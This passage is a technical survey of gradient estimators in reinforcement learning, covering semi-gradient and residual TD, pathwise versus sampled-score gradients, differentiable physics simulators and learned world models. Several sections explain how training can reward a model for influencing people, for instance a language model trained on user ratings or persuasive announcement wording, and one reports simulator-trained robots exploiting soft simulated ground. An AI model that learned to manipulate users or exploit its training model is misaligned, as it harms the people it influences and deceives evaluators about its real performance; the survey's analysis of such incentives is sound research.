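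Recent theory has narrowed the gap from both sides. On the semi-gradient side, Settai, Kozuno and Ito (2026), in *On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD*, studied networks with two layers and, in effect, infinitely many neurons. Training adds random noise and a penalty on large parameters. If the target were frozen, these would draw the network toward one best fit at a rate that the paper calls ρτ. The target moves with the network, and a constant Lₚ limits how strongly. They proved that training converges exponentially fast to a single solution whenever

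Lₚ < ρτ.

The ratio Lₚ/ρτ plays the same role as εβ/γ in the theory of repeated retraining. Both limit how much of the difference between two starting points remains after one round of fitting to fixed targets. The noise and the penalty also shift the solution away from the true values, and Settai and colleagues bound the size of that shift. The result covers average updates in an idealized network, so it explains how semi-gradients can be stable but doesn't guarantee that a given program will be stable.

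Kang and Jang asked how much recorded data Bellman residual minimization with the second model needs. They studied a "soft" form of the problem, which replaces the choice of the best action with a smooth average that favours good actions. With n independent transitions and T training steps, the excess error is at most of order 1/n + 1/T. The earlier guarantee for this type of training was of order 1/√n, so a hundred times more data now cuts the data part of the bound by a factor of 100 instead of 10. The proof assumes that the slope of the loss can be small only where the loss is close to its minimum, a property that earlier work established for very wide networks.

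Most of this theory concerns the values of a fixed policy. In *Bellman Residual Minimization for Control*, Lee and Yang (2026) studied the search for the best policy, where the target contains the value of the best next action. Taking the maximum over actions gives the loss kinks and possibly several local minima. They proved that, for linear models, a suitable form of gradient descent still approaches points where the loss has no downhill direction. Projected value iteration, which repeatedly fits the model to its own targets, has no such guarantee.

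Such a point need not be a good solution, and a small Bellman error does little to guarantee accurate values when γ is near 1. With γ = 0.99, Lee and Yang's bound allows the squared error in the values to be as large as the squared Bellman error multiplied by 10,000 times the number of state-action pairs.

### Language models

Text generation avoids the double-sampling problem. The state is the prompt plus the tokens (words or pieces of words) written so far, and the action is the next token. Adding a given token to a given text always produces the same next state, so a second sample of that state would be identical to the first.

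Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, built a training method on this. They treat the raw scores that a language model gives to possible next tokens as action values, so they need no separate critic. Since a maths answer usually earns a reward only at the end, they add up the errors over the whole answer before squaring. Each intermediate value appears once as a target and once as an estimate, and the two cancel. For an answer with total reward R, this leaves

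(V(s₁) − R/β + log π(answer) − log π₀(answer))².

Here V(s₁) is the model's value for the prompt, π and π₀ are the probabilities that the current model and a fixed reference model give to the answer, and β sets the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The gradient passes through everything that depends on the current model.

The method reached 30.5 percent on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model. Across six mathematics benchmarks, it averaged 1.3 percentage points higher than GRPO, a standard method that samples several answers to each question and reinforces the better ones. It also outperformed PPO, an older method with a separate critic, while using 22.5 percent less training time and 33 percent less GPU memory. The margin over GRPO is small, but the result shows that full gradients through a model's own values can work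 at this scale.

The argument from determinism applies only to a single answer. In a conversation, the next state also includes the user's reply, which can vary even when the model writes the same text, so the double-sampling problem returns. The model's output also affects what the user does.

### Does moving the target influence the world?

In *policy evaluation*, the policy is fixed and the model only estimates its values, so the rewards and transitions don't depend on the model's parameters. In the A-split, the coin stays fair and B still gives a reward of 1 whatever the table contains. Neither update therefore has an influence term, even though a residual gradient lets the learner lower its loss by moving its own target, which resembles steering. The worst result is a table of wrong value estimates.

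Training can create pressure to change the environment only if the estimates affect events. Suppose investors respond to the estimate for A, so that the chance of reaching B is 0.36 + 0.4V(A), the response function from the concert example. The outcome of training then depends on which paths the gradient follows.

| Gradient passes through | Estimate for A | Chance of reaching B | Estimate for B | Estimate for C |
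|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current estimate only (semi-gradient) | 0.6 | 0.60 | 1 | 0 |
| Current and next estimates (residual gradient, one sample) | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Current estimate and investors' response | 0.8 | 0.68 | 1 | 0 |
| Both estimates and investors' response | 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

The residual gradient distorts the estimates for B and C but still gives an accurate estimate for A. It differentiates the value of the next state but treats whether that state was B or C as a constant. Training favours a higher chance of B only when the program also differentiates the investors' response or selects estimates for A by the loss they produce.

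More often, the estimates affect the world through a policy that acts on them. Suppose an agent at A could choose between two actions, one leading to B 30 percent of the time and the other 70 percent. Semi-gradient learning would value them at 0.3 and 0.7, and the agent would pick the second. The stop-gradient on the target does not prevent this, because the pressure toward B comes from choosing the action with the highest value.

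DDPG uses both kinds of gradient. Its critic learns by semi-gradient, which holds the target constant. Its actor learns from the derivative of the critic's value with respect to the action, which estimates how a small change in the action would change future reward. The actor is therefore trained to influence its environment, whether or not the critic's gradient passes through its own target. Stopping the gradient between critic and actor would remove this training signal, and the actor has no other.

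## Two ways to estimate the effect of an output: differentiating a model and scoring samples

DDPG's actor learns by differentiating a model of what its action will lead to. A system can also learn the effect of its outputs without this derivative, by trying slightly different outputs and comparing their scores. Most methods that train a policy use one of these estimates or combine them.

### The two estimators

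Both estimates need some randomness in the output. Here x is the output, p(x; θ) is the probability that a model with parameters θ produces it, and f(x) is the loss after the world has reacted to it. Training needs the gradient of the expected loss, E[f(x)].

The *pathwise gradient* treats the random output as a fixed formula applied to noise, x = g(ε, θ), where the distribution of the noise ε doesn't depend on θ. A forecast with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, for example, is θ + σε. The parameters now sit inside the loss, so the program can differentiate each sample with the chain rule and average the results:

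∇E[f(x)] = E[∇f(g(ε, θ))].

The *sampled-score gradient* differentiates the probability of the output instead of the loss. Since ∇p equals p∇log p,

∇E[f(x)] = E[f(x) ∇log p(x; θ)].

For the Gaussian forecast, ∇log p is w/σ², where w is the amount by which the noise moved the forecast. The estimator multiplies each trial's loss by w/σ², and gradient descent then shifts θ toward outputs with low loss. According to *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019), several groups derived this estimator in the 1960s, one of them while designing nuclear reactors. Reinforcement learning researchers know it as REINFORCE, the name Ronald Williams gave it in 1992.

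The pathwise gradient requires a differentiable model of everything between the output and the loss. The sampled-score gradient requires only the final score, so f can be a black-box simulator or the behaviour of real people. However, a small change in θ must not make new outputs possible. For example, if x is uniform between 0 and θ, raising θ makes larger values of x possible. If the loss is x itself, the true gradient is ½, but the sampled-score formula gives −½.

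### The cost of the same gradient

At a forecast of 0.6, the concert website's whole gradient, −0.08, is influence. Suppose the website adds noise w, with standard deviation σ = 0.1, to each forecast. If its training program contains the response function, the derivative of the expected loss for one noisy forecast is −0.08 + 0.4w, which averages −0.08. If the website instead publishes the noisy forecasts, records the loss at each concert and multiplies it by w/σ², the average is also −0.08, so both methods include the full influence term.

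To bring the standard error down to 0.02, the pathwise method needs four random draws and no concerts, while the sampled-score method needs about 9,000 concerts. The latter figure assumes that the program subtracts a constant, called a *baseline*, from every loss. Subtracting it reduces the noise and leaves the estimate's average unchanged, because ∇log p averages zero. Without a baseline, the sampled-score method would need about 24,000 concerts.

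The gap in variance usually widens in larger problems. If the loss is a sum of D terms, the variance of the sampled-score gradient can grow with D², because every term adds noise to a parameter's gradient, even if the parameter doesn't affect that term. The variance of the pathwise gradient has a limit that depends on how steep the loss is, not on the number of dimensions. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* adds that when the loss is steep enough, the sampled-score gradient can have the lower variance.

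Sampled-score training can reinforce only the effects of outputs that have been sampled. A website that always published exactly 0.6 would have no variation to learn from. If the program includes a response model, the pathwise gradient pushes the forecast up before any reader has seen a higher one. An auditor watching the published forecasts could in principle observe the effects that sampled scores reinforce, but pathwise training can favour an effect that has never occurred, or one that never will occur if the response model is wrong.

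### When the response is a step

*Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) works out when the two estimates agree. With Gaussian noise and under mild conditions, the sampled-score gradient is correct on average even if the outcome jumps. The pathwise gradient is correct on average if the dynamics have no jumps and the loss is smooth, but jumps can make it wrong. The paper's basic counterexample is a step function, 0 below a threshold and 1 above it.

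Suppose a reader buys a ticket only when the forecast is above 0.5, and the website trains its forecasts to sell tickets. It publishes forecasts around 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.1, so about 16 percent of them exceed 0.5 and lead to a sale. Raising the average forecast by one percentage point would raise that share by about 2.4 points, so the true gradient is about 2.4. But an infinitesimal change in any single forecast doesn't change the reader's decision. Every sampled derivative is therefore zero, and so is their average, however many samples the program draws. Their variance is also zero, so it does not reveal the error.

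The pathwise gradient here includes none of the forecast's influence on sales, but the sampled-score gradient does include it, because sales occurred only when the noise pushed the forecast well upward. A batch of 100 trials gives an estimate of 2.4 with a standard error of about 0.6. Some of the sampled forecasts still have to exceed the threshold of 0.5, though. If the forecasts centred on 0.1, only about one in 30,000 would, and the website might never record a sale.

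A developer could replace the threshold in the response model with a gradual slope, perhaps just to make training run better. This restores the influence term, but how well the pathwise gradient estimates it depends on the slope's width. In the table, the reader's chance of buying rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 across a band centred on 0.5. Forecasts again centre on 0.4, and each batch has 100 samples.

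| Width of the band | Samples that land in it | Derivative inside it | Standard error of the pathwise estimate | Batches that return exactly zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 48% | 5 | 0.25 | Almost none |
| 0.02 | 4.8% | 50 | 1.1 | 0.7% |
| 0.001 | 0.24% | 1,000 | 4.9 | 78% |
| 0 (a step) | 0% | None | 0, around the wrong value | All |

With the widest band, the pathwise estimate is more precise than the estimate from sampled scores, whose standard error stays near 0.6 at every band width. With a band of 0.001, the pathwise estimate is still correct on average, but most batches give zero, and a batch with one sample in the band gives 10, four times the true value. Suh and colleagues call this *empirical bias*, where the estimate from a finite batch looks precise but is far from the true value because the batch has missed rare, very large derivatives. It arises in physics simulators that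 smooth an abrupt change over a narrow range. For example, friction reverses when an object starts to slide the other way, and a simulator may spread that reversal over a narrow range of speeds.

### Mixing the two estimates

Suh and colleagues compared the estimators on small physics problems. In one, a block had to push a second block to a goal over 200 time steps, with their contact modelled as a spring. The pathwise gradient did better when the spring was soft, with a stiffness of 10, and sampled scores did better at 1,000. In another, a ball had to transfer as much momentum as possible to a pivoting bar. The pathwise gradient kept adjusting the aim to transfer more momentum until the ball missed the bar, and it could not recover. Some of the sampled throws missed, so training on sampled scores settled on a safer aim. The choice of estimator can change the behaviour that training produces,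 as well as how quickly training produces it.

Their remedy, the *alpha-order estimator*, is a weighted average:

α × pathwise gradient + (1 − α) × sampled-score gradient.

An obvious rule is to give more weight to the estimate with the lower variance. At a step this rule fails completely, because the pathwise samples are all zero and get all the weight. Suh and colleagues therefore added a constraint,

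ε + αB ≤ γ,

where B is the distance between the two estimates, ε is the margin of error of the sampled-score estimate and γ is the error that the developer will tolerate. In the ticket example B is 2.4. With a margin of 0.6 and a tolerance of 1, α can be at most 0.17. If the margin alone exceeds the tolerance, the program uses only sampled scores. The mixture matched the better estimator on the pushing tasks. In a simulated tennis game it learned slightly faster than sampled scores alone, while the pathwise gradient produced a player that still missed many balls.

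### The 2026 re-examination

Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, reran these experiments and confirmed that empirical bias occurs. Weighting by variance alone gave wrong gradients near the collision when a ball could hit a wall, even with 1,000 samples, and it stalled on the friction and tennis tasks.

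The alpha-order estimator avoided these failures, but it needed a different tolerance for each task, from 0.005 for the ball and wall to 10 million or more for stiff pushing. It also worked poorly with small batches. With 10 samples instead of 1,000, the margin of error reached the tolerance and α dropped to zero, so the estimator used only the sampled scores, which were noisiest with so few samples.

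Onoda and colleagues proposed a different check, called DDCG, that compares the spread of the losses with the spread of the derivatives. On a smooth function, losses can vary a lot only if the derivatives are large or vary too. If the losses vary while the derivatives stay near zero, as happens with ticket sales at the reader's threshold, DDCG treats this as a sign of a jump and uses only sampled scores. Otherwise it weights the two estimates by variance. A single setting worked on all the tasks from the original paper, and varying it from 0.1 to 0.9 hardly changed performance on the optimization tasks.

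The re-examination also changed the explanation for one of the original results. Onoda and colleagues had expected the pathwise gradient to be biased in stiff pushing, but it was only noisy. Both the alpha-order estimator and DDCG chose weights close to those that variance alone would give.

They then tested three standard simulated robot tasks: CartPole, the four-legged Ant and the one-legged Hopper. To make bias more likely, they made contact 10 times stiffer than usual for Ant and 50 times stiffer for Hopper. IVW-H gave the best results on both. It weights the two estimates by variance separately at each time step and for each component of the action, and has no test for jumps. If bias were the main obstacle on these two robots, some alpha-order tolerance should have beaten ordinary variance weighting, but none from 10 to 1 million did. Variance therefore seems to matter more there. A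 reader with a sharp threshold is probably more like the ball and wall, since a single crossing decides the outcome.

### Long chains and chaos

When an output affects the outcome through many steps, the pathwise gradient contains a product of one factor per step. If each step multiplies a small change by 1.1, 400 steps multiply it by about 4 × 10¹⁶. If each step multiplies it by 0.9, the change shrinks to almost nothing. In a *chaotic* system, where tiny differences in the starting state grow into large ones, the product becomes enormous.

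Metz, Freeman and colleagues demonstrated this in *Gradients are Not All You Need* (2021) with Ant in Brax, a differentiable physics package. Averaged over the policy's random choices, the loss was a smooth function of the parameters. But the variance of its pathwise gradient grew exponentially with the number of steps, because the program differentiates each run before averaging. Georgiev, Srinivasan and colleagues found a similar pattern for a ball that rebounds off a wall in *Adaptive Horizon Actor-Critic for Policy Learning in Contact-Rich Differentiable Simulation* (2024). With 1,024 samples, the gap between the two estimates stayed small until the ball hit the wall and then grew. Their upper bound on this gap includes the steepness of the dynamics raised to the power H − 1, where H is the number of steps.

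Estimating the gradient from sampled scores avoids multiplying the model's derivatives across steps. Suh and colleagues showed that if the total loss stays within a fixed range, the upper bound on this estimate's variance grows linearly with the number of steps. On a double pendulum, a standard example of a chaotic system, the pathwise gradient was noisier than this estimate over long horizons.

Metz and colleagues could not train Ant by backpropagating through 400 steps, despite an extensive search over settings. Limiting the size of the gradient did not help either. Inserting stop-gradients at regular intervals worked, but only for a narrow range of interval lengths. When the stops were too frequent, the robot learned to lunge a short distance and stay on its feet. Each stop removes from the gradient the effect of earlier actions on everything after the stop, so with frequent stops the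 robot is trained only on the immediate effects of its actions, unless a learned value function estimates the later ones. PPO, which uses sampled scores, easily outperformed all of these attempts.

That comparison no longer holds everywhere. In *∇Mimic*, Lu and Chen (2026) traced exploding gradients in a humanoid robot's training to isolated samples. In one batch of 131,072, a single gradient was 2.2 billion times the median, while the great majority were ordinary. Scaling down the whole batch to contain that gradient would wipe out the information in the others, so they limited each sample's gradient separately, relative to the median. Their robot took 20 minutes to reach a target score for imitating recorded human movements, which PPO had not reached after six hours. The task suits pathwise gradients because its reward points toward the recorded movement almost everywhere. *Same Physics,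 Different Gradients*, a survey of differentiable physics by Shu, Huang and colleagues (2026), treats whether a derivative is correct and whether it helps training as separate questions, and calls the quality of gradients the least settled part of the subject.

### Why text blocks the path

A language model writes by choosing one token at a time, based on a number called a *logit* that it computes for every possible token. A small change in the logits usually leaves the chosen token the same, but a large enough change abruptly replaces it with another. As *Neural Bayesian Sequential Routing* (2026) notes, the derivative of picking the highest-scoring option is zero almost everywhere. An ordinary pathwise gradient therefore can't pass back through the text to the language model, even if the training program contains a differentiable model of the reader. *Towards Identification and Intervention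 of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) deals with this obstacle in a setting where a second model judges whether an answer is safe and the gradient has to pass from the judge back to the model that wrote the answer.

Several *relaxations* replace the hard choice with something differentiable. The simplest is a *soft token*, a blend of the candidate words' numerical representations, weighted by their probabilities. If the logits for "likely" and "unlikely" are 1 and 0, the next model receives a blend of 73 percent "likely" and 27 percent "unlikely". *Drifting Objectives for Refining Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2026) proves that the gradient then reaches the logits, provided the next model is differentiable in its inputs. But real readers never receive such a blend, so a model of readers may respond to it unrealistically.

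The *Gumbel-softmax* relaxation imitates random sampling more closely. It adds random noise gₖ to each logit hₖ and gives token k the weight

exp((hₖ + gₖ)/τ) / Σᵢ exp((hᵢ + gᵢ)/τ).

The temperature τ controls how close the result is to a single token. A low temperature is more realistic, but it makes the derivative nearly always close to zero and occasionally very large, as a narrow band does in the ticket example. Developers often start with a high temperature and lower it during training. *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026) reports that lowering it too quickly severely damaged performance.

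A *straight-through estimator* uses the chosen token in the forward pass and the derivative of the soft version in the backward pass. The next model then receives real tokens, but the gradient comes from a different calculation than the loss. *TokenChain* (2025) uses this method to train a speech recognizer through a second speech model that takes the recognizer's discrete output as input. In *GeoMotionGPT* (2026), which turns human movement into tokens, removing the straight-through step raised the final reconstruction error from 0.36 to 0.99 and left 323 of the 512 tokens unused. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (2026) blends soft and hard tokens, with a weight that depends on the model's uncertainty about each token.

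Passing a gradient from the judge to the writer is also harder when the two divide text into different tokens. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* handles this with a table that matches tokens with the same spelling. In a simulated conversation, the user's replies are also text, so the gradient would need a relaxation at every turn.

Sampled-score methods need only the probability of the model's text and the score it earned, which is one reason methods such as PPO and GRPO suit language models. The score can come from a real user's rating or purchase, so training can reward a language model for influencing users even though no derivative connects its words to their reactions.

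## Training through simulators written to be differentiable

A robot's output is usually a set of continuous numbers, such as joint torques or thrust, so it doesn't block gradients the way text does. A *differentiable simulator* can compute the derivatives of its later states with respect to earlier actions, which lets gradients pass from a command's physical consequences back to the command.

### One update, forward and back

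A physics simulator advances in short time steps. Each step takes the current state s (all positions and velocities) and the action a, and returns the next state F(s, a). If F consists of differentiable operations, the program can backpropagate through it as through a layer of a neural network. Xu, Makoviychuk and colleagues (2022), in *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation*, write the backward pass for one step as

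∂L/∂sₜ = (∂L/∂sₜ₊₁)(∂F/∂sₜ) and ∂L/∂aₜ = (∂L/∂sₜ₊₁)(∂F/∂aₜ).

Repeating this step by step carries the gradient from the end of a rollout to its beginning.

Suppose a drone starts at rest and should reach a point 1 metre ahead after two seconds. Its policy has one parameter, k, and sets the acceleration to k times the remaining distance. In each one-second step, the simulator adds the acceleration to the speed and then adds the speed to the position. With k = 0.2, the forward pass gives:

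| Step | Acceleration | Speed | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.56 |

The loss is the square of the remaining distance, 0.44² = 0.194. The backward pass starts at the final position, where the loss changes by −0.88 per metre. The derivative for the acceleration in step 2 is also −0.88. The acceleration in step 1 moves the drone during both steps, which would double the derivative to −1.76. But a drone that is further ahead after step 1 accelerates less in step 2, which changes the derivative to −1.584. Multiplying each derivative by the remaining distance at that step and adding the results gives −2.288 for k. With a step size of 0.05, k rises to 0.314, and the next flight ends at 0.84 metres with a loss of 0.024.

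The acceleration affects this loss only by moving the drone. The direct term is therefore zero, and the whole gradient is influence.

### Contact with the ground

The forces on a drone in free flight are mostly smooth, but a walking robot's feet keep hitting the ground. In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion via Differentiable Simulation*, Schwarke, Klemm and colleagues (2024) trained a four-legged robot with pathwise gradients under three contact models.

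| Contact model | How it computes the force | What the robot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Soft | A spring pushes back harder the deeper the foot sinks | Hopping |
| Hard | A solver finds the impulses that keep the foot out of the ground | Odd foot placement, sometimes ending in failure |
| Smoothed | The hard-contact solver scales each impulse by a gradual curve | A stable gait |

The curve in the smoothed model is 1/(1 + e^(−κd)), where d is the depth of the foot in the ground, negative while the foot is above it, and κ is the stiffness. With distances in metres, a foot 1 centimetre above the ground receives 38 percent of the full impulse when κ = 50 and 5 percent when κ = 300. This force is unphysical, but it makes the contact force depend on the foot's height before the foot lands, so the gradient can include the effect of landing.

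Time steps cause a further problem with hard contact. A ball that doesn't bounce should come to rest at ground level wherever it starts, so the derivative of its final height with respect to its initial height should be zero. But most simulators check for contact only at the start of a step, and by then the ball may have sunk into the ground by an amount that depends on its initial height, which makes the derivative wrong. According to Schwarke and colleagues, shorter steps make the simulated motion more accurate but don't improve this gradient.

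The program also has to differentiate the contact solver, which repeats a calculation until the impulses settle. Schwarke and colleagues fix the number of repetitions and backpropagate through all of them. Lu and Chen instead differentiate the conditions that the final impulses satisfy, treating the set of active contacts as constant. Their gradient includes the effect of pressing harder with a foot that is already on the ground, but not of making a new contact. Some derivatives also become infinite, for instance when the robot's feet almost touch each other, so their engine holds the geometry constant in the backward pass when the gap is below 1 millimetre.

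Soft contact makes training easier, but the resulting policy may work only in the simulator used for training. In *Bundled Contact Gradients*, Aditya, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated humanoid to run, jump, fight and dance, then tested it in MuJoCo, a different simulator. The robot fell in all 20 test runs with κ = 50, in 16 with κ = 100 and in none with κ = 300. At κ = 50, its feet sank 11 to 14 millimetres deeper during training than in MuJoCo. The policies probably depended on the soft ground, which would be *model exploitation*, where optimization produces gains that exist only in the model.

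Stiffer contact makes the gradients noisier, so Aditya and colleagues smooth them only at hard impacts. When the contact force exceeds 400 newtons, the program simulates ten copies of the robot with slightly different foot positions and speeds, and continues from their average. Training reached rewards similar to PPO's with less than a tenth of the samples. In MuJoCo, the tracking error for the fighting motion was 13.5 centimetres, compared with 34.3 for PPO. PPO had a slightly lower error on the jump, although its robot never left the ground.

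### Cutting the rollout

Smooth contact does not prevent gradients from exploding over long rollouts. Xu and colleagues found that a simulated humanoid's gradient over 1,000 steps had a magnitude above one million. Their method, *short-horizon actor-critic* (SHAC), divides the rollout into windows of 32 steps and stops the gradient between them. Within each window, the policy learns to maximize

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ³¹r₃₁ + γ³²V(s₃₂),

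where r is the reward at each step, γ is the discount factor and V is a critic that estimates the total reward after the cut. The critic learns by temporal differences, with its targets held constant.

The gradient of the critic's estimate, V(s₃₂), flows into the last state and back through the window, so training still rewards actions for their effects after the cut, as far as the critic predicts them. If the drone's rollout stopped after step 1, an exact critic of the final loss would have slopes of −0.704 with respect to position and −0.88 with respect to speed. These add up to −1.584, the same derivative that full backpropagation gives for the first acceleration. Without the critic, SHAC failed to learn a reasonable policy on any of the four tasks in the main comparison.

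SHAC gained the most on a model of the human lower body with 152 muscles, where it matched PPO's reward in about 35 minutes, more than 17 times faster than PPO and with 382 times fewer simulation steps. It was also 30 times faster than SAC, which trains its actor through a critic as DDPG does. After an hour and a half, SHAC had twice the reward of PPO or SAC. On simple tasks such as swinging up a pole on a cart, the methods' training times were much closer.

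Georgiev and colleagues designed *adaptive-horizon actor-critic* (AHAC) to place the cuts so that contacts with very large derivatives stay out of the window. With a single robot, the program can end the window whenever such a contact occurs. Robots simulated in parallel hit the ground at different times, so AHAC learns one shared window length during training. For Ant, the length settled at 29 steps, about one stride. Fixing it at 29 from the start worked less well.

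Across five locomotion tasks, AHAC earned 40 percent more reward than PPO. On Ant it earned 41 percent more, although PPO had trained for three billion steps, about 100 times as many as AHAC. On the muscle model, SHAC beat PPO by 44 percent and AHAC beat it by a little over 60 percent. SHAC's 44 percent gain is smaller than the doubling Xu and colleagues reported, perhaps because Georgiev and colleagues trained PPO until it stopped improving. All these comparisons used simulations with soft contact.

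After Lu and Chen limited the gradient of each sample, windows of 64 steps outperformed windows of 32 on their humanoid. They attribute this to the longer windows relying less on the critic's imperfect estimates.

A programmer can also stop only part of the gradient. *Accelerating Visual-Policy Learning through Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (2025) describes a one-line change to SHAC that treats the policy's observations as constants but keeps the physical effect of each action on later states in the gradient. In the drone example, this would ignore that a drone further ahead accelerates less, changing the derivative for k from −2.288 to −2.464. The paper reports performance comparable to the original method.

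Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Newton's Laws*, multiply the gradient by a factor below 1 at each step backward, so it fades gradually. They reason that a drone can't yet see distant obstacles, so training it to avoid them only adds noise. They also stop the gradient through the desired velocity, which depends on the drone's own position. The policy therefore gets no credit for moving somewhere that makes its target easier to meet.

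### Engines and robots in 2025 and 2026

Most simulators in common use still offer limited gradients. In their October 2026 survey, Lu and Chen report that PhysX provides none and that no release of MuJoCo Warp, the version of MuJoCo for graphics processors, is differentiable. Genesis lacks gradients for some collision operations. Newton, an open-source engine founded by NVIDIA, Google DeepMind and Disney Research, treats the direction of contact as constant. Lu and Chen's own engine computes gradients through the full contact model in less time than it takes to simulate another step, but it supports only one robot, the Unitree G1 humanoid, on flat ground.

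NVIDIA's *Announcing Newton, an Open-Source Physics Engine for Robotics Simulation* lists differentiable physics among the engine's features. But the training example in NVIDIA's *Newton Adds Contact-Rich Manipulation and Locomotion Capabilities for Industrial Robotics*, which accompanied version 1.0 in 2026, uses PPO, which does not need the simulator's gradients, to teach a robot arm to pick up a cube.

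Policies trained with these gradients work on real robots. Song et al. transferred a walking policy to a four-legged robot without further training (*Learning Quadruped Locomotion Using Differentiable Simulation*, 2024). They ran the rollouts in an ordinary simulator and took the gradients from a simplified model that treats the robot as a single rigid body. Schwarke, Klemm and colleagues also transferred a policy without further training, but trained it entirely in a differentiable simulator, which they believe was a first for legged robots (*Learning Deployable Locomotion Control via Differentiable Simulation*, 2025). Aditya and colleagues then transferred their running, jumping, fighting and dancing policies to a real G1, though they support this with videos rather than measurements.

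Training through differentiable simulators has progressed further with drones, probably because drones rarely touch anything. Zhang and colleagues modelled a drone as a point mass, and their policy flew a real one through a forest at up to 20 metres per second. Training the policy took a tenth of the samples PPO needed. *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) alternates training between a differentiable simulator and real flight, and raised a drone's peak speed from 2.0 to 7.3 metres per second in about 100 seconds of flying.

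### Simulated populations

An *agent-based model* simulates each member of a population individually. In a typical epidemic model, each person is susceptible, infected or recovered, and can catch the disease from infected contacts. Infection is a random jump from one state to another, so the ordinary derivative is zero or undefined.

*Differentiable Agent-Based Simulation for Gradient-Guided Simulation-Based Optimization* (2021) replaces the discrete states with real numbers and the jumps with steep logistic curves, much as smoothed contact does for a foot hitting the ground. In the median run, only 0.19 percent of people ended in a different state than in the original model. *Differentiable Agent-based Epidemiology* (2022) keeps the random draws, estimates gradients through them, and connects the simulator to neural networks for fitting, forecasting and evaluating policies.

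The same simulator can serve two purposes. Suppose cases multiply each week by β(1 − u), where β is the transmission rate and u is the share of contacts that a distancing rule removes. After two weeks, 100 initial cases become 100β²(1 − u)².

To fit the model to a past outbreak without restrictions, a researcher sets u to zero and compares the simulated count with the recorded count, say 225. Gradient descent then moves β to 1.5. The recorded count is a fixed label, and the researcher only learns about the disease from this fit.

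To choose an intervention, the researcher fixes β at 1.5 and uses the number of future cases as the loss. At u = 0, the derivative of the loss with respect to u, the fraction of contacts removed, is −450, so removing 1 percent of contacts would prevent about 4.5 cases. Gradient descent therefore raises u. Only this second use optimizes what happens in the world, and it has an effect only if someone carries out the intervention.

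*Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025) covers both uses in one epidemic model with nine adjustable quantities. Three describe the disease: how fast it spreads, how fast people recover and how many are infected at the start. The other six describe quarantine and distancing, including when each begins and ends. A start date is another abrupt switch, so the program has to smooth it or estimate its effect another way.

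Gradient-based methods don't always give the best fit. *Differentiable Agent-Based Simulation for Gradient-Guided Simulation-Based Optimization* compared them with two evolutionary search methods, which need no derivatives, in an experiment with 10,000 simulated people. The evolutionary methods put about 0.7 and 1.1 percent of people in the wrong state, compared with 1.9 to 2.2 percent for the gradient-based methods.

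### The channels in the code

A gradient through a hand-written simulator can include only the effects that were written into the simulator. The humanoid simulators contain a body and a floor but no people, so their gradients cannot train the robot to impress or frighten a bystander, even if the real robot does both. Sampled-score training in the same simulator has the same limit.

One of the nine quantities in the epidemic model is the probability that people obey a quarantine, so the gradient can show how many infections greater obedience would prevent. But none of the nine describes how an announcement changes people's willingness to obey, so the optimizer can't find a persuasive message. If a programmer added a differentiable model of how the wording of announcements affects obedience, and let the optimizer adjust the wording, the same training would favour persuasive wording.

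A simple channel can produce behaviour that looks social. Zhang and colleagues trained several drones together, representing each one to the others as a spherical obstacle. The loss had terms only for speed, collisions and smooth flight, and none for cooperation. But when six real drones had to swap sides through a narrow gate, some waited, followed others or backed away to let them through.

Some simulators now include parts learned from data rather than written by hand. The system in *Learning on the Fly* (2026) learns a correction to its drone simulator from real flight data, then retrains the policy through the corrected simulator, adapting to an unfamiliar disturbance within five seconds. If the disturbance responds to the drone's own movements, the correction could capture that response, giving the policy a way to influence the simulated disturbance that no programmer chose to include.

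## Training through world models learned from data

A developer can learn the whole simulator from data instead of using data to correct a hand-written one. A neural network trained to predict the next state is differentiable, so gradients can pass through it even when the real system, or the simulator that produced the training data, provides none.

### Early learned models

In 1989 Derrick Nguyen and Bernard Widrow trained a neural network to steer a simulated trailer truck as it backed up to a loading dock. They could measure how far from the dock the truck ended up, but they had no labels for the correct steering angle at each step. They therefore trained a second network, the emulator, to predict the truck's next position from its current position and steering angle. They then backpropagated the final parking error through a chain of emulator copies, one per time step, to the steering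 network.

Jürgen Schmidhuber described a more general system in 1990, in a report whose title began "Making the World Differentiable". According to Zidan and colleagues, the system paired a controller with a module he called a world model, which learned to predict future inputs from earlier inputs and actions.

A learner is often given a target outcome, such as a hand position, but not the action that produces it. Michael Jordan and David Rumelhart called this learning from a "distal teacher" in *Forward Models* (1992). A forward model, which predicts the outcome from the action, can convert an error in the outcome into a correction to the action. They noted that the model need not be exact. If the hand lands 3 centimetres too far left, the program can measure that error in the world and use the model only for the derivative.

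In 2015, Heess and colleagues extended the idea to stochastic policies and environments with *stochastic value gradients* (SVG). SVG(∞) differentiates through the learned model along a whole trajectory. SVG(1) uses the model for one step and a learned value function for the rest, and SVG(0) uses only a critic, much like DDPG. The model-based versions compute derivatives at states the system actually visited, so prediction errors don't build up from step to step.

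### The training loop

Most current systems instead let the policy act inside the model, in a loop of five steps:

1. The policy acts in the world or in a simulator, usually with some random noise added to its actions. The program stores each state, action and next state.
2. The world model trains on these records to predict the next state. It may also learn to predict the reward.
3. The program freezes the world model's parameters, picks a recorded state and alternates between policy and model for a fixed number of steps, the *horizon*.
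4. It adds up the predicted rewards, plus a critic's estimate of the rewards beyond the horizon, and backpropagates the total through the model to the policy's parameters.
5. The updated policy collects new records, and the loop starts again.

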